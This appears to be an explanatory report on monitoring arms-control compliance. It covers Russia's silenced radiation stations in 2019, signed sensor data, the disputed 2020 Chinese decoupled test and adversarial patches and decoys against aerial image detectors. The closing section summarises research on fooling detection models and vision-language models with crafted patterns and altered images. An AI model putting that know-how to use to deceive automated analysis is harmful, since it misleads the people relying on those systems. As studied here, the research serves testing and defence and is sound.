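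Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the Middlebury Institute in California, calculated the odds that the failures were a coincidence. Pollack (2019) wrote in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* that it was extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would independently go quiet within days of each other, and even less likely that they would do so just after a nearby accident. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of seven stations had a 5 percent chance of failing in any week, independently of the others, five or more would fail in the same week about once every 3,000 years.

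The calculation assumes that the stations failed independently, which may not be true. Russia's Defence Ministry operated all of them, and a fault in a shared link could have stopped several transmitting at once. But a shared fault should not have stopped them in two stages that roughly followed the wind. The two stations that kept transmitting, at Ussuriysk and in Kamchatka, were away from the plume, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019). Bilibino, in the far north-east and off the edge of Zerbo's map, fits the pattern less well. On balance, a deliberate shutdown is much more likely than an accidental failure, though no one has produced direct evidence of an order. Experts interviewed for DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* were convinced that the blast and the shutdown were connected.

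Withholding data in this way is a form of manipulation, even if every reading that does arrive is accurate. The host can let the instruments transmit normally and cut them off only when there is something to hide. Delaying the data can also help the host. Peleduy and Bilibino were back by 20 August and began sending the data from the missing days, which suggests that the detectors had kept working and only the transmission had stopped. Either a network fault or a deliberate cut could explain this, but in both cases Russia could examine the readings before anyone else did.

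Jeffrey Lewis, a colleague of Dalnoki-Veress, thought the effort was pointless. He told Reuters that the network was "too dense for one country withholding data to hide an event". Lewis was clearly right about the event itself. Middlebury researchers had linked the accident to a nuclear-powered missile through satellite images and the tracking signal of a ship that carries nuclear cargo. Russia's own weather service later named four radioactive isotopes found in the nearby city, which confirmed that nuclear fission had taken place.

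Silence may have been more effective at hiding the engine's design than at hiding that something had happened. The mix of isotopes in the air can reveal what sort of device released them, and sometimes a good deal about how it was built. Pollack thought the four published isotopes were not enough for that. Meduza judged that the best-placed stations outside Russia were in Mongolia and northern China, since the wind was blowing away from Norway. By the time a cloud has travelled that far, it is thinner and its short-lived isotopes have largely decayed. A dense network makes it hard to conceal that something happened, but the host country controls the nearest stations, which still have the best evidence of what it was.

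### Signatures, seals and health data

Engineers who design monitoring equipment for use on a rival's territory must assume the host may tamper with it. Their main defence against altered readings is the digital signature. The sensor holds a secret number, the private key, and uses it to calculate a signature from each reading and its time. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but cannot produce a valid one without the private key. If someone changes even one digit of the reading, the check fails. The host can also read everything the device sends, to confirm that it is not being used to spy, without being able to forge the data. The test-ban network's stations sign their data, and some cameras now sign photographs the same way.

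A checksum offers no such protection, because anyone who knows the formula can calculate a valid one for a false reading. Some public maps don't even use checksums. In December 2024, after reports of mysterious drones over the United States, people spread alarm with false readings on a map run by a company that sells personal radiation meters. Santamarta's *Addressing the Exploitation of Radiation Fear* explains that a user needed only two identification numbers to post a reading, and that the map itself seemed to display both, so anyone could have posed as any station.

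If the Chernobyl detectors had signed their readings and the website had published the signatures, a program on the server could not have invented a spike that passed the signature check. Signatures would not have stopped the program from blocking true readings, however. Numbering the readings in sequence would have shown which ones were missing but would not have recovered them, and the same is true of the silent stations in Russia.

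The private key also needs physical protection, because a host that can copy it can sign any data it likes. Designers therefore put the sensor and its key in a tamper-indicating enclosure, a sealed case that shows visible damage or erases the key if someone opens it. A determined host can still open the case, so inspectors must be able to return and check it for tampering.

State-of-health data is a running record of an instrument's condition, such as its temperature, battery voltage, clock and, in an air-sampling station, the airflow through its filter. It helps an analyst distinguish a real event from a fault or a crude attack. The Chernobyl detectors send a simple version. Each contains two separate radiation-counting tubes and marks a reading as suspect if both register strange pulses at the same moment, a sign of electrical interference. The public copies of the data omitted that mark.

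Even with all three protections, a signature proves only which device produced a reading and that nobody has changed it since. During the accuracy checks of November 2020, the detectors correctly measured the source that technicians held beside them, but the high values appeared on the public map and a Ukrainian environmental group raised the alarm. Had those readings been signed, they would have passed every test without reflecting radiation levels in the zone. A host that wanted to hide a release could feed clean air into a sampling station's intake, and the flow meter would still read normally. Catching this takes a camera on the site, a surprise visit or a second instrument that the host does not control.

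Signatures also depend on mathematics that somebody may one day break, and in 2026 AI began to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with one of the company's AI models, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Against a weaker version of HAWK, the attack runs in a few hours. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), others can easily confirm that it works because it recovers private keys and can then sign messages of the attacker's choice. In a monitoring network, the same ability would let a host sign false readings without opening the sealed case.

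HAWK was not protecting any system in use, so the result did not expose existing sensors. A flaw in one scheme also does not automatically carry over to others that rest on different mathematics. Anthropic also reported a new attack on AES, a very widely used cipher, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. It said that neither finding currently affects any production system. Monitoring equipment, however, may stay in a sealed case on foreign soil for decades, so its designers need a way to replace the signature scheme without letting the host break in. Inspectors also need independently dated copies of old readings, because anyone who breaks a scheme later could forge records from years before.

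## The alleged Chinese nuclear test of June 2020

In the radiation cases, someone was suspected of altering or withholding readings after the instruments made them. A state can also weaken a signal before it reaches any instrument. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hidden it by "decoupling". The United States circulated the speech as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. Decoupling means setting off the device in a large underground cavity, so that less of its energy passes into the rock as seismic waves. China denies the test. The main public evidence is a faint signal at one station in Kazakhstan.

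### How a cavity muffles an explosion

In an ordinary underground test, rock or backfill closely surrounds the device. The blast vaporises the nearest rock, crushes a much larger volume and pushes everything outward. Farther out, where the pressure is below the rock's strength, the rock flexes and springs back instead of breaking. The push at the boundary between the broken and flexing rock sends out the seismic waves, which are stronger when the blast displaces more rock inside that boundary.

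In a large enough cavity, the hot gas expands before it presses on the wall. The pressure stays below the strength of the rock, so the wall flexes without breaking and far less movement passes into the ground. Making the cavity even larger doesn't reduce the movement further, because the lower pressure acts on a larger wall and the two effects cancel.

The seismologist Ivan Kitov (2026) writes in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that a one-kiloton device, equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT, needs a cavity about 20 metres in radius. The cavity's volume must be proportional to the yield, so a yield of 380 tonnes would need a radius of about 14 metres, and 10 kilotons would need about 43 metres.

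The United States measured the effect in a salt dome in Mississippi. A 5.3-kiloton test called Salmon left a cavity there in 1964, and a 380-ton device called Sterling exploded inside it two years later. According to a 2012 US National Academies report, summarised in Liang (2026), *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the greatest muffling on record, in a salt dome, cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70. The report put the factor at 20 to 40 for hard rock. The Soviet Union also tested a nuclear device in a salt cavity and set off chemical explosives in limestone. Kitov gives a factor of about 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-shaped cavities.

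The type of rock at Lop Nur, China's test site, therefore matters. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, call the site suitable for decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. But the underground tests took place in the Kuruktag and Kyzyltag mountains, according to *Geology of the Chinese nuclear test site near Lop Nor*, and Liang says they were in granite and other rock. A decoupling factor of 70 is probably too high there. Hard rock also has cracks through which radioactive gas can seep to the surface, and Kitov thinks the gas could reveal a test that seismometers missed.

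### From magnitude to yield

The alleged test had a magnitude of 2.75. Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of ground movement, so each whole step means ten times as much. Seismologists convert it to yield with an equation fitted to past explosions, of which a standard version is

m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(Y)

where Y is the yield in kilotons. With m at 2.75, log10(Y) is (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75, or −2.27. That makes Y about 0.0054 kilotons, or 5 tonnes. If a cavity had cut the apparent yield 70-fold, the true yield would be about 380 tonnes, much the same as Sterling's.

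The constant 4.45 suits hard rock in old, stable regions such as eastern Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had its main test site. Hotter rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves, so a constant of about 4.05 fits better there. With that constant, the same magnitude implies more than three times the yield.

| Setting of the explosion | Reduction in apparent yield | True yield with 4.45 | True yield with 4.05 |
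|---|---|---|---|
| Packed in rock, no muffling | None | 5 tonnes | 18 tonnes |
| Tunnel-shaped cavity | 5 to 10 | 27 to 54 tonnes | 90 to 185 tonnes |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 110 to 220 tonnes | 370 to 740 tonnes |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 380 tonnes | 1,300 tonnes |

Past tests at Lop Nur favour the higher constant. Waldhauser and colleagues give yields of about 1 to 650 kilotons for these tests, with magnitudes of 4.5 to 6.5. With the higher constant, the equation predicts magnitudes of 4.45 and 6.56 for the smallest and largest yields. This good match proves little if seismologists calculated some of the yields from the magnitudes.

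Specialists have reached similar figures. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, estimated 3 to 15 tonnes without muffling. The US State Department's figure is 10 tons, which *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach, 2026), an analysis for the German research institute SWP, multiplies by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons. These estimates are reliable to an order of magnitude at best. The equation is based mostly on data from far larger explosions, and an error of 0.3 in the seismic magnitude, which is easy to make with one station, changes the estimated yield by a factor of 2.5.

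### The 500-tonne threshold

The CTBTO, the test-ban organisation, says its worldwide network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. The equation gives a magnitude of 4.2 for a 500-tonne explosion. The ground movement on 22 June was about 30 times smaller than an event of that magnitude would produce.

Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told the Geneva conference that the network registers "extremely small events" but cannot always determine their origin (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026).

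The threshold also applies only to unmuffled explosions. In a hard-rock cavity that cut the apparent yield 20-fold, a test could approach 10 kilotons and still look like 500 tonnes. But the cavity would have to be more than 80 metres wide, and the builders would have to dispose of over 300,000 cubic metres of rock without satellites detecting it. A test of a few hundred tonnes would need a cavity about 25 to 30 metres wide, which would be much easier to dig in secret.

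### One station and two events

DiNanno's speech gave a date for the alleged test but no supporting data. On the day of the speech, the CTBTO said its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026). NPR (2026) reported that Jeffrey Lewis, the analyst who had thought it pointless for Russia to silence its stations, searched public seismic data and also found no sign of an explosion.

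On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the event's magnitude, its time (09:18 UTC) and the station, in Kazakhstan about 450 miles from Lop Nur. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion. The same day, Floyd (2026) said the network had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart, but that the data alone could not establish their cause.

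Osugi finds it unclear why the CTBTO had not mentioned the small signals before. The February 6 statement was a response to reports of tests in the hundreds of tonnes, and perhaps nobody thought signals this small were relevant until Yeaw gave the exact minute of the alleged test. Even so, saying that nothing looked like a test is a stronger claim than saying that the cause is unknown.

The American case rests largely on the shape of the waves. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and produces strong compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along their direction of travel. An earthquake, in which two blocks of rock slide past each other, usually produces stronger shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. NORSAR found strong compressional waves relative to the shear waves, as an explosion would produce. But a fault sends out waves unevenly, so an earthquake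 can look like an explosion from one direction. Recordings from other directions would normally show which it was, but only the station in Kazakhstan had a usable recording. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told Brumfiel that the institute could neither confirm nor deny a nuclear test.

The location is uncertain for the same reason. Floyd's two sets of coordinates are about 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them well over 100 kilometres from the test site. A single station works out an event's direction from small differences in when the signal reaches each of its sensors. For an event about 720 kilometres away, an error of five degrees shifts the estimated location by about 60 kilometres. The two events could therefore have happened in the same place, which may or may not have been the test site.

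Rombach interprets the two signals as an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity. That would explain the 12 seconds between them, but it is hard to reconcile with a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes. Full muffling requires the cavity wall to stay intact, and a collapse so soon after the blast suggests that the blast had broken it. The muffling would then have been weaker and the device probably smaller. Rombach also calls both signals explosions, which the CTBTO does not.

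*Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, notes that in 1997 the CIA at first mistook a similar signal from an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test. It adds that a large conventional blast or a subcritical experiment, both of which the treaty allows, could also explain the 2020 signal. In a subcritical experiment, explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

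Earthquakes occur near Lop Nur, and one of magnitude 4.8 struck close to the site in February 2022. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) compared its waves with older recordings and found them more like those from past earthquakes than those from past tests. The comparison was far easier than it would be for the 2020 event, because the 2022 earthquake moved the ground about 100 times as much.

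### Searching below the threshold

Most seismic monitoring begins with a simple detector that compares the average shaking over the past few seconds with the average over a longer period, and reports the arrival of a wave when the ratio passes a threshold. The detector does not use the shape of the wave, so it misses signals that barely rise above the noise.

In template matching, a program slides the recording of a known event along new data and marks the places where their shapes agree. Waves from nearly the same spot travel the same path through the Earth, so the recording of a small new event looks like a faint copy of an old one. Kitov, who says the method can lower the detection threshold about tenfold, applied it to the network's data for the region around Lop Nur from 21 to 23 June 2020.

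The CTBTO's reviewed bulletin lists one event in the region for those three days, with a magnitude of 3.87. Kitov's program found 30, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred at hours that suggest mining, in places with a record of it. No analyst reviewed the program's list, and Kitov does not identify any of the events as a test.

The search might also have missed a blast in a place with no earlier recorded event, because it might not have resembled any of the templates. The 76 templates came from a bulletin that covers 2003 onwards, and China's last acknowledged test was in 1996, so none of them was a known Chinese nuclear explosion. Liang cites a 2020 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, which estimated that templates from known test sites could reveal new explosions of a few tons or less.

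Machine learning can reduce this dependence on nearby templates. A neural network trained on many thousands of labelled recordings learns what arriving waves generally look like, so it can detect them even where no earlier event has been recorded. Another network can learn to distinguish explosions from earthquakes using finer details than the ratio of compressional to shear waves. Lori Dengler, who writes a column for the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), suspects that AI is one reason the 2020 event has resurfaced, but calls this a guess.

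Near the threshold, such models probably help more with finding events than with explaining them. Developers have very few muffled nuclear tests to train on, so they have to use mine blasts and chemical explosions, often from other regions. A high score for "explosion" would then mean that the signal resembles a blast that may be legal. Seismic waves alone cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear. Each one-unit drop in magnitude also brings in roughly ten times as many earthquakes, so a model that mislabels 1 percent of them as explosions would give ten false alarms in 1,000 events instead of one in 100.

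A state might also time a test to coincide with an earthquake. Kitov notes that even template matching has great difficulty picking out signals among the aftershocks of a very large earthquake, because the background consists of similar waves. A tester would have to keep a device ready until such an earthquake struck. The bulletin's only event on 22 June came 80 minutes after the alleged test, too late to mask it.

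For the smallest tests, an instrument close to the device would be more useful than a better seismic model. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) uses machine learning to estimate fission yields from gamma rays. But a few metres of rock stop gamma rays, so the host state would have to allow the instrument near the device.

### What an absence of evidence is worth

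Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change, searched several databases without finding a seismic event at the site, and concluded that there were no indicators of a test. They also called the images inconclusive, since China could have used another part of the site or left nothing visible on the surface. They cited Floyd's February 6 statement, which did not mention the two small events, to confirm their seismic search.

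The value of an image that shows no sign of a nuclear test depends on how often a real test would leave one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China tested. If the images would look unchanged nine times in ten after a well-muffled test, and 98 times in 100 without a test, then seeing no change lowers that chance only to 28 percent. But if the analyst suspected an unmuffled five-kiloton test, and the seismic network would miss one only once in 100 times, detecting nothing would lower the chance from 30 percent to less than half a percent.

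Decoupling makes a lack of traces nearly worthless as evidence. People can read it as a sign of successful hiding or as a sign that nothing happened, depending on whether they already suspect China. Osugi points out that nobody has announced detecting radioactive particles or gas, which would be direct evidence of a nuclear explosion. That counts somewhat against a test, but a well-sealed cavity could have contained them.

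### The accusation as a possible pretext

China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing pretexts to resume its own testing. The timing lends some support to its claim about pretexts. In October 2025 President Trump had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno made the accusation while explaining what the order meant. Rombach notes that the American moratorium on testing allows a return to testing if another state tests, so the charge could have a legal use whether or not it is true. The State Department's April 2025 report on arms-control compliance and the Pentagon's December 2025 report on China did not mention Chinese nuclear testing, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026).

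American suspicions predate Trump's order. A State Department report published in June 2020 raised concerns about excavation and explosive containment chambers at Lop Nur and said China had frequently blocked data from its own monitoring stations. A former senior official told CNN that the information about the 2020 test had been declassified, which might explain why the 2025 reports left it out. In March 2026 The Washington Post reported that US intelligence agencies believe China carried out a series of very small tests, according to United24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban*. Yeaw would not tell Brumfiel whether the government had evidence beyond the seismic data.

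Washington did not invent the signal. The CTBTO and NORSAR both found it in data from a third country, at the minute Yeaw gave. If the accusation is manipulative, it is because officials expressed too much certainty about a weak recording. The public data make an explosion a serious possibility but not a near-certainty, and they give even less support for a nuclear one. A government that had tested in secret would also have good reason to call the accusation a pretext.

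Inspectors could have looked for physical evidence at the site, but the treaty allows such visits only once it is in force. Nine more states must ratify it before then, including China and the United States. The Biden administration invited observers from the other recognised nuclear powers to the American test site in Nevada, but China and Russia declined.

On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve detection of decoupled tests (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment*). The explosion took place in a tunnel (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). If Washington publishes the recordings, seismologists elsewhere, including in China, could compare them with the 2020 signal; otherwise, other governments will have to trust Washington's comparison.

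## Printed patterns and decoys against automated image analysis

Software that searches aerial images for vehicles can miss one that a person would see at once if its roof carries a specially designed pattern, called an adversarial patch. The patch leaves the image as sharp as before, whereas the underground cavity that China allegedly used in 2020 would have weakened a signal before it reached any instrument. In some simulations, patches defeat a detection model almost completely, but in the few outdoor tests from above, they either worked at low altitude or hardly worked at all. Netting and dummy weapons are much older, often cheaper, and can fool people too.

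### Why a meaningless pattern can hide a vehicle

An attacker can use the mathematics of training to adjust the picture instead of the model's numbers. For each pixel, the attacker's program calculates whether a slight change in colour would raise or lower the model's confidence that a vehicle is present. It then changes every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the confidence, and repeats this thousands of times.

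The printed pattern usually looks like coloured noise to a person. It works because some of the features a model learns to rely on mean nothing to people. A person recognises a truck largely by its shape, whereas the model adds up thousands of small pieces of evidence about edges, textures and colours. A pattern that changes each piece slightly can therefore change the total a lot. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, cites a 3D-printed turtle whose pattern made a model identify it as a rifle.

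To hide a car, Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, look for the pattern that makes this sum as small as possible:

highest confidence score + a × unprintable colour + b × fine detail

The first term is the model's highest confidence that any part of the image contains an object. The second grows as the pattern's colours move away from those a printer can reproduce. The third adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, to penalise sharp changes that printers and cameras would blur. The weights a and b set how much the second and third terms count.

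The penalty on fine detail helps the attacker up to a point. In Woo and Lee's simulations, a pattern designed without it cut the model's confidence by 33 percent. A moderate penalty increased the cut to about 80 percent, but a very heavy one reduced it to 47 percent because the pattern had become almost a single colour.

### Altering the file and altering the scene

An attacker with access to a rival's network or data link can alter the image file itself. This is technically easier than using a printed pattern, because the attacker has the exact picture that the model will see. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured this advantage on 24 simulated aerial images in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. Patterns designed separately for each image defeated the model in all 24 cases, while a single printable pattern meant to work on any vehicle defeated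 it in only 10.

But Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, doubt that anyone with such access would bother, since an intruder in the network could do far more damage in other ways. Altering the scene needs no access. It also gets past a digital signature, which can't detect a poster on a roof. However, the attacker has to cope with whatever angle, light and resolution the rival's image has.

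Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. Those who have a copy can calculate the effect of each pixel directly, which researchers call a white-box attack. In a black-box attack they have no copy, so they build a stand-in model, design the pattern to fool it, and hope the pattern also works on the real one.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much less effective attacks become when the attackers know less about the model. They used a simple model that sorted small everyday pictures into ten categories and was right 73 percent of the time on normal pictures. Attackers who knew everything about the model cut its accuracy to 8 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Those who knew neither its design nor its training data still cut it to 18 percent, and those with partial knowledge got results in between.

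Keeping the model secret therefore gave little protection in that test. But these attackers could change every pixel of the image file, and a printed patch may lose more of its effect against an unfamiliar model. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), citing earlier work in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, note that patterns designed against one common detector work poorly against another.

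### Tests with real cars

Du and colleagues ran one of the first tests of printed patches seen from above. They filmed three cars from two places, a building at a height of about 40 metres above a side street and a drone 60 metres above a car park. Some cars had a patch about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof, and others stood between three printed strips on the ground. The researchers had full knowledge of the detector, a version of the widely used YOLOv3 they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars.

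The researchers compared the detector's average confidence with and without the patch. On the side street, confidence fell to between 0.197 and 0.343 of the original score with roof patches, and to 0.429 and 0.748 with the strips. In the car park, the ratios with roof patches were 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746 for the three cars. If a car normally scores 0.9, a ratio of 0.343 lowers its score to 0.31, well below a typical threshold of 0.5. A ratio of 0.746 lowers it only to 0.67, so the detector still marks the car.

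In 2026 Woo and Lee repeated the simulated part of this work. The strips around the car cut the score by 85.51 percent, compared with 72.59 percent for the roof patch, but outdoors the roof patch did better. Woo and Lee think this is because strips on the ground work only if they line up with the car, so small placement errors or a change of angle can spoil them, while a roof patch moves with the vehicle. Their outdoor figures are Du's measurements from 2021, so both papers rely on the same field test of three cars.

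RAND's test was less encouraging for an attacker. Hartnett and colleagues designed patches to fool four versions of a common detector. The detectors' accuracy fell sharply when the researchers pasted the patches into image files. The researchers also drove a Jeep around a desert property in California with printed patches about 1.2 metres square on its roof, and filmed it with a drone, mostly from about 120 metres. They found no frame in the drone footage in which a patch worked as intended.

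The RAND report by Zhang and colleagues, which seems to describe the same test, gives a slightly more favourable account of the patches. Below about 30 metres, the detector sometimes drew its box in the wrong place or split the Jeep into two objects. The two accounts probably disagree partly about what counts as success, since a rival who sees the Jeep as two objects has still found it. In both accounts, the patches failed from higher up.

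Du and colleagues also had images much closer to their test conditions than RAND did. They designed each patch with hundreds of photographs of the same street or car park, taken from about the same height as the later test. RAND used existing collections of images. The closest match was a set of photographs RAND had taken of a Humvee in the California desert for an earlier project. Another collection consisted of satellite pictures in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a pattern designed with it was meant to be 48 metres wide. RAND printed it 40 times smaller. In a separate check on image files, shrinking a patch to 89.5 percent of its size was enough to cancel its effect.

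So the RAND result is good evidence against patches printed without careful rehearsal, but weaker evidence against patches in general. A state could do much of that rehearsal because it knows its own bases, can photograph them from the air and can buy commercial satellite images of them. But it cannot easily rehearse for the rival's choice of camera and angle.

### What altitude does to a fine pattern

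A camera cannot record detail smaller than one of its pixels. Each pixel records the average colour of the ground it covers, so from far enough away a red and green chequerboard becomes a uniform brown. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that this colour mixing weakens a patch whenever distance or software changes its apparent size.

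Shrestha and colleagues calculate the loss with a short formula:

ρ = R × g / s

Here R is the number of coloured squares along one side of the design, s is the length of that side in metres, g is the width of ground that one camera pixel covers, and ρ is the number of squares that fall across one pixel. Their design has 256 squares along a side of 2 metres. If each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, ρ is 256 × 0.056 / 2, or 7.17. Each pixel then averages about 51 squares, and most of the fine pattern disappears.

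The same formula shows what would happen to that decal in the aircraft and satellite images that RAND used for training:

| Image | Ground covered by one pixel | Squares across one pixel | Pixels across the whole decal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low drone | 5.6 cm | 7.2 | 36 |
| Aircraft | 15 cm | 19 | 13 |
| Satellite | 30 cm | 38 | 7 |

In the satellite image the decal is about seven pixels wide, which leaves an attacker about 45 coloured dots to work with. The decal would have to be almost 11 metres wide to cover as many pixels as it does in the drone image. A warehouse or a large ship has room for that, but a missile truck does not. Zhang and colleagues estimated more pessimistically that patches against distant sensors would need to be at least the size of football fields, and concluded that only fixed or rarely moved targets could use them.

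A designer can limit the damage by using larger blocks of colour from the start. Bagley and colleagues did this for patches that hide people from a detector, and the improvement persisted in physical tests. But a pattern with fewer blocks is less able to mislead the model in the first place.

Simulations agree with the formula. Shrestha and colleagues tested a printable decal against the model they had designed it for. With the camera pointing almost straight down, the decal succeeded on 69 percent of vehicles when the camera was 19 to 30 metres up, but on only 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, it worked 29 percent of the time when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical, and never when the camera was more than 60 degrees from vertical.

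### The pattern or the covering

Any large object on a vehicle's roof can confuse a detector, whatever pattern it carries. To measure the effect of a calculated pattern, researchers need to compare it with a control patch of the same size that lacks the pattern. Shrestha and colleagues included a control in every comparison. They placed 2-metre decals on three vehicles in a computer-generated city, made 2,534 test images and ran four detectors on them. The table shows, for each detector, the share of previously detected vehicles that it missed once the decal was added.

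| Detector | Calculated pattern | Ordinary design of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| RetinaNet | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% |

Covering the roof accounts for about nine-tenths of the apparent success against FCOS and YOLOv8n, and a little over a third against Faster R-CNN. The calculated pattern did much better against some models that label each pixel instead of drawing boxes. One of these, DeepLabv3, lost 77 percent of vehicles under the pattern and 17 percent under the ordinary design, though another lost fewer than 2 percent under either. Whether patches work therefore depends heavily on the model.

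Woo and Lee's own figures support the point about covering, although Woo and Lee attribute most of the drop in detection to the calculated pattern. The detector's mean average precision, a measure that counts both missed and false detections, fell from 56 on clean images to 6 with the pattern on the roof. But a roof patch of random noise had already lowered it to 20, which is more than 70 percent of the drop. For strips at the sides of the car, random noise accounts for only a little over a third of the drop, so the calculated pattern accounts for most of it there.

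Shrestha and colleagues then printed their decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed them from distances scaled to match a real aircraft's height. In 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, the detector found the vehicle every time, with or without the decal. With zero successes in 21 attempts, the decal's true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or 0.133, at 95 percent confidence. That is just above the simulated rate of 0.121, so the test could not show whether printing had weakened the attack.

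Even the limit of 0.133 may be too low, because it treats the 21 photographs as independent. They were taken from only seven camera poses, and photographs from the same pose probably give the same result. With seven independent attempts, the limit would be about 0.35. The team also warns against applying its figure to full-size vehicles outdoors, since paint, sunlight and a moving aircraft could change the result. The session's one success came at a simulated height below the range being tested. This is consistent with the decline in success with altitude, but one success is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

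### Radar images and vision-language models

A radar satellite sends out pulses and records the echoes, so the colours of a printed patch don't affect its images. An attacker has to change the echoes. The usual tool in research is the corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles that send a pulse straight back and appear as a bright spot. *SAIPAS* (2025), which simulates such an attack, says that nobody has yet physically demonstrated one against software that recognises targets in radar images.

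Zhang and colleagues simulated placing a reflector about 30 centimetres wide on top of military vehicles, which lowered the detector's score from 57 to 32. Reflectors placed at random in the scene had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its score on vehicles with reflectors returned to 56. A reflector also creates a bright spot, which in an empty field could draw attention to a launcher that someone is trying to hide. Transmitters that send false echoes could do better, but they would also deceive a human analyst, so the attacker would not need a trick aimed only at AI.

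Newer systems use vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them. An attacker could alter an image so that the model gives a chosen wrong answer, such as describing a full airfield as empty. *GeoThreat* (2026) presents such an attack on models that interpret satellite images. The attack alters an image to mislead several stand-in models at once, so that it is more likely to mislead a model the attacker cannot inspect. The paper reports weaknesses in both general-purpose models and those built for satellite images.

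In most of these attacks, the attacker controls the image file, which is the easier case. *InfraPatch* (2026), a study of grey patches against models adapted to infrared images, notes that existing tests typically alter the whole image or judge success on a single task. It also cites work in which hardening the encoder, the part of a model that processes images, made other vision-language models with the same encoder more robust. Since many models share encoders, a weakness in one encoder may likewise affect every model that uses it. None of this shows how a vision-language model would handle a patch on a real truck photographed by a satellite from hundreds of kilometres away.

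### Dummies, paint and tarpaulins

Hartnett and colleagues argue that a patch matters only if it works better than easier methods. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a plastic sheet. Likewise, a shed or a tarpaulin hides a launcher from both the model and the analyst at any altitude, and the state hiding it doesn't need to know anything about either. A patch has an advantage only if the launcher must stay in the open and the rival relies on software to notice it.

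Deceivers can also invent targets. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies set out dummy landing craft in the east and south-east of England to suggest that they would cross to Calais. Those dummies had to convince German aircrew and photo interpreters. Against a model, something cruder may do. An aircraft painted on a runway has the right outline from above, but it casts no shadow and gives no aircraft-like radar echo. A careful analyst should notice both, while a model trained only on overhead photographs may have learned neither. (The threat has already produced its own fakes. A picture of a painted aircraft silhouette in Iran turned out to be AI-made.)

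It is harder to say how often dummies and painted shapes fool detection models, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately left decoys out of their experiments and the other vehicle-patch studies measured how well patches hide vehicles. The nearest evidence comes from Hartnett's altered image files, in which patches also made the detectors report many objects that were not there.

Decoys do not need to fool an analyst for long to be useful. If a state parks 90 dummies around 10 real launchers and a rival's model marks all 100, nine in ten marks are false. People must then check each one, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they eventually have to ignore the system. Jacob Simpson, writing in 2020 in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, treats the loss of trust as the main purpose and suggests that a single successful deception might permanently damage a commander's faith in the software.

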